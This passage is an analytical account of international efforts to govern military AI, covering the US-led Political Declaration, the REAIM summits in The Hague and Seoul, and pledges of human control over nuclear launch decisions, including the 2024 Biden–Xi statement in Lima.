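The published totals are hard to compare, partly because some include the United States and others don't. Steene and Jenks report that Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, while Depp counts 31 original signatories. The U.S. State Department's release of 13 November lists 45 countries besides the United States, for a total of 46. Later that month, Vergun (2023) reported 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, an article from the Pentagon's news service. Horowitz gave a total of 51, including the United States, on 9 January 2024. According to Akin Gump, the total was 54 when the endorsing states first met that March.

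More than half of the endorsers on the November list were European, but the list also included Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. Horowitz said he was proud that the supporters were "not just the usual suspects". No Latin American country was on the list, and several governments in that region were campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Dominican Republic joined later, as did Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine.

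China is not on the official list, although some press reports have said that it endorsed the Declaration, probably confusing it with other texts. On the day of the American launch, China joined the REAIM summit's separate "Call to Action", as Reuters reported in *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In early November 2023, it also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on general AI safety. Horowitz confirmed in January 2024 that China and Russia had still not endorsed the US-led Declaration. In Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, analysts said that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its own military options.

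India, Iran, North Korea and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had also not endorsed the Declaration as of March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Depp adds Israel and Pakistan to the list. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France had endorsed it. Depp also noted that Norway, a close military ally, and the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems, had not.

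DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that Israel and Ukraine stayed out at first because both were using AI in their wars. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Ukraine endorsed the declaration within months, while still at war.

### The plenary and the working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary in closed session at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, 161 representatives of 60 countries attended, some of them online. Forty-six countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, among others, described how they were turning the measures into national policy. Participants repeatedly raised unintended bias, because a system trained on poor data might mistake civilians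 for combatants.

Pentagon officials also demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance they had published the previous November. Matthew Kuan Johnson, its chief architect, said afterwards that the next task was to move from principles to tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles". But the toolkit was an American product, and using it was voluntary.

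The plenary set up three working groups to continue until the next one. Breaking Defense described how they divided up the measures:

| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable records, training (E, F, G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, bias (B, C, D) |

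The United States took the most technical subjects because, as acting Assistant Secretary of Defense Madeline Mortelmans put it, the Pentagon had a "particular comparative advantage" in them. American officials wanted a plenary every year, each with a different host, with workshops and war games in between. They planned the second plenary for 2025.

This work produced at least one paper, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, which was written to support Canada's leadership of its group. It is a background study, not a standard agreed by the endorsing states. At a UN side event recorded by UN Web TV, supporters also presented the Declaration as a route to expert exchanges and training. The second plenary seems not to have taken place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* mentions one plenary and the creation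 of the working groups, and reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025.

### Shared practice or a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty attacked the Declaration on the day it appeared. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A clear majority wanted binding rules, but the consensus requirement allowed the United States and other opponents to block them. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine efforts to get a treaty.

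Experts at the Arms Control Association were more polite. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Shannon Bugos traced the American initiative to the Geneva talks, where many states supported a binding ban. Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but objected that any state could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity".

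Another complaint is that the Declaration required nothing new of the United States, which wrote it. Depp supports the Declaration but says the February version essentially restated the principles in other US policy documents. NATO allies had accepted similar principles in 2021. He warns that a government which talks only to those who already agree with it "is simply writing down an existing norm". The Declaration could still serve as a model for countries that want one and have no policy on military AI, and the American organisers had such countries in mind. One State Department official told Breaking Defense that the meetings would help less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they bought the technology.

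The drafters replied that they were building up state practice, meaning what armed forces actually do. Mortelmans called this the Declaration's purpose and said the document was "not just a piece of paper". The State Department official denied any attempt to bypass the UN talks in Geneva, and argued that disagreement over autonomous weapons should not hold up progress on other subjects, most of which those talks don't cover. For example, Project Maven, an American intelligence program, and Israel's Gospel help people choose targets but are not autonomous weapons, so they fall under the Declaration but outside the talks. The November text also commits endorsers to promoting the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere.

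In 2026, Horowitz and Kahn made a broader version of this case in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They argued that armed forces mostly want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively, and that binding rules that diplomats negotiate slowly may no longer fit what is happening in the field. Horowitz had promoted the Declaration while at the Pentagon, so he was partly defending his own work.

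There is little evidence that the Declaration drew its supporters away from a treaty. Austria led the oversight group while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared in Geneva that they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument, but did not specify whether it should be legally binding (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the SIPRI yearbook). Eighteen of them had been on the American list of the Declaration's supporters in November 2023. The United States also kept negotiating in Geneva. In May 2023 it and six other governments proposed draft articles, though these restated existing law and the Geneva group did not adopt them. The Declaration may still have made it easier for Washington to resist a treaty by giving it something else to offer, but Washington had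 already been resisting one for years.

The claim that shared practice has to come first is not much better supported. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the previous year's SIPRI chapter, report that in 2024 the states in Geneva broadly supported measures to reduce risk. The discussion covered testing, legal reviews and training, largely the same topics as the Declaration, but the states disagreed about whether such measures should be binding or voluntary. The states had been discussing these measures for years, so the Declaration deserves little credit for their agreement, and that agreement had not settled the legal question. The Declaration also does not specify how much shared practice would justify binding rules, and its working groups had only about ten months before the administration changed, which was hardly enough time to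 find out.

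## The REAIM summits in The Hague and Seoul, 2023–2024

The first REAIM summit, where the United States launched its declaration, grew out of a Dutch parliamentary motion. In April 2019 the lower house asked the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on potential new weapons of mass destruction. The foreign minister decided to do this through a conference on military AI, which became the summit, and explained why in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), the house's file on security policy. The summit produced a non-binding text that does not mention weapons of mass destruction, but ministers told the house afterwards that they had carried out the motion.

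### Why the Dutch went outside the UN

The CCW talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons. The Dutch also wanted to discuss software that analyses data, processes intelligence or advises commanders, and they wanted companies and universities to take part, because civilian firms develop most of the technology. Holding their own conference let them choose the subject and the guests. They also had a commercial interest, and the 2021 letter calls a level playing field for Dutch companies essential.

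Dutch ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022) that they did not intend the conference to take decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW in Geneva. By then they had begun detailed talks with 17 countries about what the conference might agree on.

Four days after the summit, a member of parliament asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons and strongly regulate AI in the defence industry. The ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to move the subject up the political agenda and contribute to stronger regulation in time (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023). They added that few states supported negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, and that a treaty might not work without the major military powers, all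 of which belonged to the CCW. Officials at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote more bluntly in a memo, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), that binding agreements make sense only if enough states support them.

### Who came and what they did

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, including 80 government delegations, attended the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, which South Korea co-hosted. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), outside organisations ran most of the 45 or so smaller sessions, on subjects such as drone swarms, cyber defence and AI in nuclear command and control. Companies and research institutes demonstrated military uses of AI in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". In an academic forum that Delft University of Technology helped to organise, researchers argued that regulators should consider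 how systems are designed, and that developers should test them in many settings because responsibility and liability depend on context.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that 1,952 participants from 96 countries attended. South Korean companies, which had useful knowledge of how military AI systems work but were also selling them, ran an exhibition in the hotel lobby. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) noted with approval that the exhibition let the companies learn about responsible use and "promote their products and technologies".

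In their *Open letter* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and eight other organisations asked the Dutch government for an immediate moratorium on developing military AI. They wanted the government to focus on the harm to marginalised communities instead of on "innovation".

Russia endorsed neither the text from The Hague nor the one from Seoul. According to DW, the organisers did not invite it to the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine.

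### The Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 numbered points, of which sixteen set out shared views and nine make up the call itself. Most of the verbs are mild, such as "recognise", "invite", "welcome" and "encourage". Governments invite one another to write national strategies on military AI, train people and exchange lessons learned. They also call on companies to share good practice as far as security and trade secrets allow.

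The endorsing states come close to promising action on only two points. They are "committed to continuing the global dialogue", and they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI. Responsibility does not guarantee control, because a commander can answer for a strike afterwards without having had any real chance to understand the software's advice or stop the attack.

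The text also addresses human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This is a sensible admission, but the text does not specify how much time is enough or what an army should do when there is too little.

The Call also warns that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too late, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it before enough testing. A government could cite this to argue for either speed or caution. On the day the Call was issued, Reuters reported that human rights experts and academics had criticised it for not addressing concerns such as AI-guided drones.

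### What the Blueprint added

The Seoul text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), has 20 points and covers several subjects that the Call to Action left out.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Responsibility, accountability and oversight | Adds "appropriate human involvement" in development, deployment and use |
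| Risk | A need to assess the risks of different uses | Names sources of risk and five uses that may need particular attention |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned | AI should not contribute to their proliferation |
| Nuclear employment | Not mentioned | Human control and involvement |
| Endorsers | 57 | 61 |

In the Seoul Blueprint, human involvement now includes "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This goes further than responsibility because it concerns what people do before and during an attack, but each state still decides which measures are appropriate. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which prepared the third summit, attributes "meaningful human control" to the Blueprint, but the phrase does not appear there. The difference matters because Dutch ministers had told parliament in 2023 that governments did not agree on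 what the term meant or whether to use it.

The Blueprint is much more specific about risk. It states that design flaws, biased data, misuse, or the way AI interacts with a conflict may cause problems, and that these may lead to an arms race, miscalculation or escalation. It lists weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as uses that may deserve particular attention.

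The Blueprint also mentions "rigorous testing and evaluation" and "comprehensive verification, validation and accreditation". "Verification" here is an engineering term for checking that a system meets its specification, which a state's own staff can do without giving other governments access. Endorsing states commit to "engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue on developing measures" such as testing, but not to carrying out the tests. The Blueprint also encourages confidence-building measures, without proposing any in particular. According to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, government representatives in Seoul called the document more action-oriented than its predecessor. The topics it covers support that description better than its commitments to discuss them do.

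The nuclear clause states that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording is almost identical to that of the practice the United States had dropped from its Political Declaration ten months earlier. The drafters added that the clause is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which may have reassured the kind of government that, in Depp's account, did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing on how to control them.

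In this clause, the endorsing states said only that human control is crucial. They did not promise to keep any particular software out of a command system, and they did not define which actions are "critical". News reports made the clause sound stronger than it is, as in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

### China's two decisions

China endorsed the Call to Action, as did the United States, Britain and France, according to the list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The other five nuclear-armed states are not on the list, which has 57 names. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives the same total. Many press reports give a larger figure, which probably comes from the Dutch foreign minister, who claimed "more than 60 countries" in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra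 at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023).

The record for Seoul is less complete, because South Korea's foreign ministry announced how many states supported the Blueprint, 61, but did not name them. Reuters and AFP both reported that China did not support it, and RSIS later confirmed this. China did, however, send a delegation, which joined the ministerial dialogue, Daum reported. It was one of about 30 countries present that did not endorse the Blueprint, by the count in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

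China had recommended in The Hague that governments work through the UN, according to Reuters. It still endorsed the Call, which committed governments to very little, so its preference for the UN cannot by itself explain its refusal in Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada links the split to US-Chinese competition for dominance in the technology. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) connects it with an earlier White House disclosure that China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans.

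China may have declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint because of its clause on human control of nuclear weapons, which was not in the Hague text. But ten weeks later Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China is unlikely to have objected to that principle itself. It may have objected to the wider wording about "informing and executing" such decisions, which would cover its early-warning and command systems, or to accepting the principle in a text that other governments had drafted. Another possible reason is that the Blueprint acknowledges the US-led Political Declaration, which China had not joined. The available evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

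### Consultations and the Global Commission

Between the summits, the organisers tried to bring in governments that had taken little part in the debate. The Dutch planned to pay for regional courses in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, would train officials who could then train others. South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore held consultations for Asia in Singapore in February 2024 (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27*, 2024). In 2025, before the third summit, Spain organised meetings in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi.

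These consultations may have won some support. Neither Kenya nor Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, is on the 2023 list, but *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists both as endorsers of the third summit's text. They might have joined without the consultations, though, and a government may host a meeting because it is already interested.

At the first summit, the Dutch foreign minister also launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain to advise on rules for military AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, ran its secretariat, and the commission's members came from politics, universities, business and civil society (HCSS, 2024). The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on 23 September 2025, and Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly, ministers told parliament (Tweede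 Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2025).

RSIS lists five core recommendations in the report:

- a legally binding agreement on keeping human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons;
- national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue between states;
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and build capacity;
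- a foundation for military AI in ethical principles and international law.

The nuclear recommendation would most directly turn a principle into a rule. It is stronger in legal form than the Blueprint but narrower in scope, covering only the authorisation of nuclear use and not everything that informs or carries out the decision. The narrower scope would be easier to define in a treaty, but the treaty would still need some means of verification.

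A permanent forum could help with that slower work. Diplomats can approve a text at a two-day summit, but they don't have time to settle what counts as a critical action or which test records a government might share. But the third summit's text included only the recommendations on national policies and on ethics and law. RSIS thinks that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals and that governments were wary of the cost of new institutions. Even the Dutch defence ministry was still studying how to carry out the commission's advice to armed forces in December 2025.

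### Broad agreement and vague wording

Supporters of REAIM argue that it builds a norm, or shared expectation, about how armed forces should behave. RSIS (2025) reasoned that a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, so managing the dangers may depend on summits like these to entrench norms that deter bad conduct. On this view, the number of countries attending matters a good deal, because a government that has heard most of the world endorse human control may find it harder to defend a weapon without it, even if it signed nothing.

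The two texts partly support this argument. The Blueprint was more detailed than the Call to Action yet had slightly more endorsers, so a modest first text did not prevent a fuller one. China declined to endorse the Blueprint but stayed in the discussion.

One objection is that many governments agreed because the wording required so little of them. They could endorse the Call to Action without changing any programme. The Helsinki Final Act was also voluntary, but its troop threshold let the United States accuse the Soviet Union of a specific breach. A government would struggle to make a similar accusation under either REAIM text, because neither sets a number or procedure for "appropriate" involvement. If other governments cannot recognise a breach, they can do little to embarrass the one responsible. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) also argues that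 the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to carrying it out.

China's behaviour seems to favour the objection, since it accepted the vaguer text and refused the more specific one. But China is only one country, and its relations with Washington could also explain those choices. In 2023 the Dutch ministers cited 80 delegations and 2,000 participants as proof that they had amply met their goal. That was fair if the goal was to raise attention, but attendance doesn't settle whether a norm exists. Better evidence would be an army that changed a system because of the Blueprint, or a government that publicly criticised another for ignoring it. The ministers' reports to parliament in 2023 and 2025 mention neither.

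The Dutch deliberately sought broad support for the Call to Action, and its mild wording probably helped them get it. China and the United States both endorsed it, but they did not both endorse the document from either later summit.

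## Human control over nuclear launch: the pledges of 2022–2024

The United States and China made one joint statement on military AI after The Hague. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in a single sentence that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a longer pledge to keep people in control of much more than that decision.

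### The promise of 2022

On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises two other nuclear-weapon states, Russia and China. The paper does not mention AI, so the promise covers any kind of automation, including the simple kinds that armed forces built decades ago.

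The three governments treated the promise as a way to reduce risk, separate from arms control. In the paper's section on arms control, they wrote that they wanted "reciprocal and verifiable" treaties. They put human control in a separate list, with statements that they did not target their weapons at any state's territory and that their procedures gave leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. They did not propose any way for other states to check these statements.

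They offered the list for the conference to endorse, which would have extended the promise to Russia, China and most of the world. But the same paper accused Russia of "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", which probably made Russia less willing to endorse it. The conference ended that August without an agreed document because Russia objected to the final draft.

The US Department of Defense published its own version in October, in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Under the review, the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". This version identifies the president as the decision-maker and also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, but keeping a human in the loop is a weaker commitment than the human control and involvement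 promised in the joint paper.

The review presents the human role as one of several protections against accidental or unauthorised launch. According to the US Department of Defense, American forces are meant to survive a first strike, so they do not rely on launching while an attack is under way. In the most plausible scenarios, the president would therefore have time for "full deliberation". This matters for human control because a president with only a few minutes may have little choice but to accept what the warning system reports.

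### The invitation to Russia and China

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western promise of human control over nuclear launch. He called it an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and said a joint commitment by the five recognised nuclear powers would be welcome, according to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia.

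Dean described the promise more narrowly than the 2022 texts did. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, in the fuller quotation that Fox News published. He said that a human being would make the decision, but in the published quotations he did not mention the actions that inform or execute it. He may have been shortening a clumsy phrase for the briefing. Still, American officials were already using the narrower form six months before Lima, so China did not necessarily insist on it.

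The call came during a brief improvement in US-China relations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had met in Beijing on 26 April, and Blinken announced that the two countries would hold their first bilateral talks on AI within weeks. Online.ua's *US has called on China and Russia*, which relays Reuters, reports that the two governments had also resumed discussions on nuclear weapons that January, although nobody expected formal arms control talks.

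The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their access to the technology. The delegations probably did not discuss who decides on nuclear use, judging by VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). In July, China suspended the nuclear talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

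Unofficial contacts may have mattered more. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the Lima statement to five years of groundwork in a "Track II" dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. Brookings convened that dialogue, so it has an interest in the claim. Such talks can let each side learn which wording the other might accept, but it is hard to show that they changed Xi's decision.

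### Two accounts of one meeting

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and each government published its own summary.

Both summaries contain the nuclear sentence. In the American one, the leaders "affirmed" the need for human control. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the two presidents "stressed" this need, and the rest of the sentence is the same. This suggests that officials had agreed on the English wording beforehand. When a reporter told National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement in advance, he did not dispute it.

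In the Chinese-language account by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, the promise is the last clause of a long sentence on AI. The clause is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it could also mean that the two sides should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of those weapons. The second meaning would be broader, because use includes carrying out the order. The ministry's English version has the narrower meaning.

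Another official Chinese version is more explicit about what the promise excludes. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, reports that the leaders stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI". The American sentence does not mention AI, and only the surrounding paragraph makes the connection.

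The summaries differ more in the sentences around the promise. According to the White House, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to consider its risks carefully. The Chinese Foreign Ministry left out that sentence and the American references to addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety, but kept the references to international cooperation and "AI for good for all". These omissions do not prove that Xi disagreed, but they leave the nuclear sentence as the only commitment on military AI from the meeting that both governments published.

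Sullivan told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed" and that the American summary would present this as an agreement. The published summary instead uses "affirmed", which fits the American habit of reserving "agree" for binding texts.

### What the Lima wording leaves out

| Text | How strong the promise is | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | The three "will maintain" control and involvement | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
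| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The United States "will maintain" a human in the loop | The same actions, for presidential decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
| Lima, US summary, November 2024 | The leaders "affirmed the need" for control | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Lima, Chinese summary, November 2024 | The leaders "stressed the need" for control | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

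The Lima wording is narrower and also a weaker promise. In 2022 the three governments said they would maintain human control, while Biden and Xi said only that it was necessary.

The word "informing" matters because people can prevent a nuclear war before any leader has to decide. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. If a government replaced an officer like Petrov with software that passed its assessment directly to the head of state, it would arguably break the 2022 promise, because a person would no longer be involved in an action critical to informing the decision. Under the Lima wording, the government could say that it had changed nothing, since the head of state would still decide.

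Governments can keep people involved at this stage and still use AI. Messmer, a Chatham House analyst, argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. A program might detect a sensor fault that a tired officer would miss. The 2022 wording would allow this as long as people remained involved, but the three governments did not explain how much involvement was enough.

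"Executing" covers what happens after the decision. Officers have to authenticate the order, pass it on and launch the weapons, and any of them might notice that something is wrong. If software did all this within seconds of a president's order, a human would still have made the decision, but fewer people could question a mistaken or forged order. The Lima statement does not cover this stage, and it does not clearly cover a decision to stop, which the Pentagon's review did include.

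The Lima sentence also does not specify when a human must be in control or which human, whereas the American review refers to the president. A leader could decide in peacetime that missiles should launch automatically if certain sensors detected an attack, and then claim to have controlled the decision by approving the rule. The wording does not rule this out, though most people would probably think it defeats the purpose of the promise.

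The narrower pledge is at least easier to define. The broader one covers "all actions critical to informing" a decision, which could include thousands of tasks, from calibrating a radar to briefing a minister, and governments would have trouble agreeing on which were critical. But the narrower pledge leaves out the stages at which armed forces have the most reason to use AI.

### The American law of December 2024

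A month after Lima, the United States put part of the principle into law through the annual defence act, which Biden signed before the end of the year (K&L Gates, *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA*). Under the US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use, and the checking of communications from those in command.

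The law is therefore mainly about execution, one of the stages missing from the Lima sentence. It calls for people to act before the weapons are used, and assumes that the president makes the decision. It mostly encourages the use of AI in the stage before the decision. Congress expressed the view that careful use could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, but asked for "particular care" not to put strategic forces at greater risk.

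Encode, a campaign group that says it helped develop the section, described it as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and control. The Pentagon had already published a broader policy in 2022, though the sentence setting it out did not mention AI. Encode also wrote, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, that the section kept "final authorization" in human hands, but the section refers to carrying out the president's decision, not to making it.

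The section is a statement of policy rather than a ban. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, and the section contains no penalty, reporting duty or definition of a "positive human action". An American court would probably not enforce it. Its advantage over the Lima statement is that only Congress can repeal it, but it gives China no rights and no way to see whether the Pentagon is following it.

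### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia does not seem to have answered Dean's call with a matching promise by the end of 2024. The nearest thing to a public response that year came at a conference in Moscow in June, when Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He replied that Russia's work on deterrence would protect it "for decades to come", according to Reuters. In the quoted remarks, he was talking about whether Russia's weapons would remain effective, not who or what would order their use.

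Russia's official principles on nuclear deterrence state that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Putin approved the principles in 2020 and revised them on 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting. The rule assigns authority within the Russian state. It is not a promise to other governments, and it does not mention AI or the stages before and after the decision.

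Russia's reluctance attracts attention partly because of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". Russian officials have confirmed little about it, but in December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty.

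Accounts of how the system works come mostly from former insiders and the researchers who interviewed them. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. The journalist David Hoffman gave a longer account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it. According to these accounts, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for flashes, ground shocks and other signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether the general staff could still communicate. If the sensors detected explosions and the general staff was cut off, a small crew in a deep bunker would have authority to launch special rockets that would fly over the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

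If the accounts are correct, Perimeter is semi-automatic: machines establish that the conditions for retaliation exist, the crew decides whether to send the orders, and machines deliver them. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered leaving out the crew but rejected the idea. The evidence therefore does not support the popular description of a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. No public evidence shows that the present version uses machine learning, but Russia has published so little about it that outsiders would probably not know if it did.

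Russia could probably accept the Lima wording without changing the system that Yarynich described, because a person would still make the last decision. The 2022 wording would raise harder questions, because sensors would give the crew its most important information and the rockets would deliver the orders without help from officers at the missile sites. Russia could reply that people built the sensors, switched them on and fired the rockets. The three Western governments never defined "involvement" precisely enough to settle such an argument.

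Perimeter therefore does not convincingly explain why Russia failed to join at least the narrower promise. Two other explanations are possible, though both are guesses. Relations with the United States had collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow had little reason to accept a principle that Washington was promoting. Russia may also see some value in leaving an enemy unsure of what would happen after a strike on its leaders.

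Russian diplomacy later concentrated on a different forum, the Geneva group of experts on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) told the UN that it wanted a substantive discussion of military AI and singled out that group. A pledge about nuclear command would not fit easily into the group's work.

### Was Lima worth anything?

Sceptics can point out that the Lima statement required neither government to change anything. Both summaries use the word "maintain", which implies that people were already in control, and the United States had made a wider promise in 2022. Sullivan came close to conceding the point when a reporter asked how imminent the threat was. He said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said the long-term danger was two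 nuclear powers with advanced AI "not being able to reach a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field.

On this view, Lima resembles the 1998 announcement by Clinton and Jiang on missile targeting, which led to neither inspection nor a treaty.

The argument for taking Lima more seriously is that China joined the statement. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made it before, and DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) reports that the two countries had never made it together. Sullivan said that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside", the Californian town where the presidents had met a year earlier. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) calls the result a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance. Ten weeks before Lima, China had declined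 to support the Seoul Blueprint, which contains the longer formula.

This delay is hard to explain if the promise had no downside for China. China may have worried that one statement about its nuclear forces would lead to demands for more, including for information about its arsenal, which is much smaller than America's. Or it may have seen that Washington wanted the statement and saved it for a meeting where it would be useful. The first explanation would mean that China had become a little more willing to discuss nuclear risks by the time it accepted, while the second would mean only that it timed its acceptance well. Sullivan declined to explain the change and told reporters to ask Beijing.

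Sullivan made a modest case for the statement. "You need to start somewhere," he said, describing it as a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He distinguished this from arms control, which he said was about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. When pressed, he said he was not predicting further steps and that China would decide whether to take them. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to the statement.

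Even so, after Lima, American officials could open future discussions with a sentence that Xi had accepted and the Chinese government had published in two languages. This was a gain for the United States, whose Department of Defense had complained in its 2022 review of "little progress" with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management despite consistent efforts. China could also cite the sentence if it suspected the United States of automating too much.

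The statement required little military sacrifice from either government and committed China to very little. It was still new for China, whose restraint matters and which had stayed out of the broader promises. The Helsinki promise on military exercises was also weak until Gorbachev accepted inspections, and neither Beijing nor Washington had made a comparable change of policy by the end of 2024.

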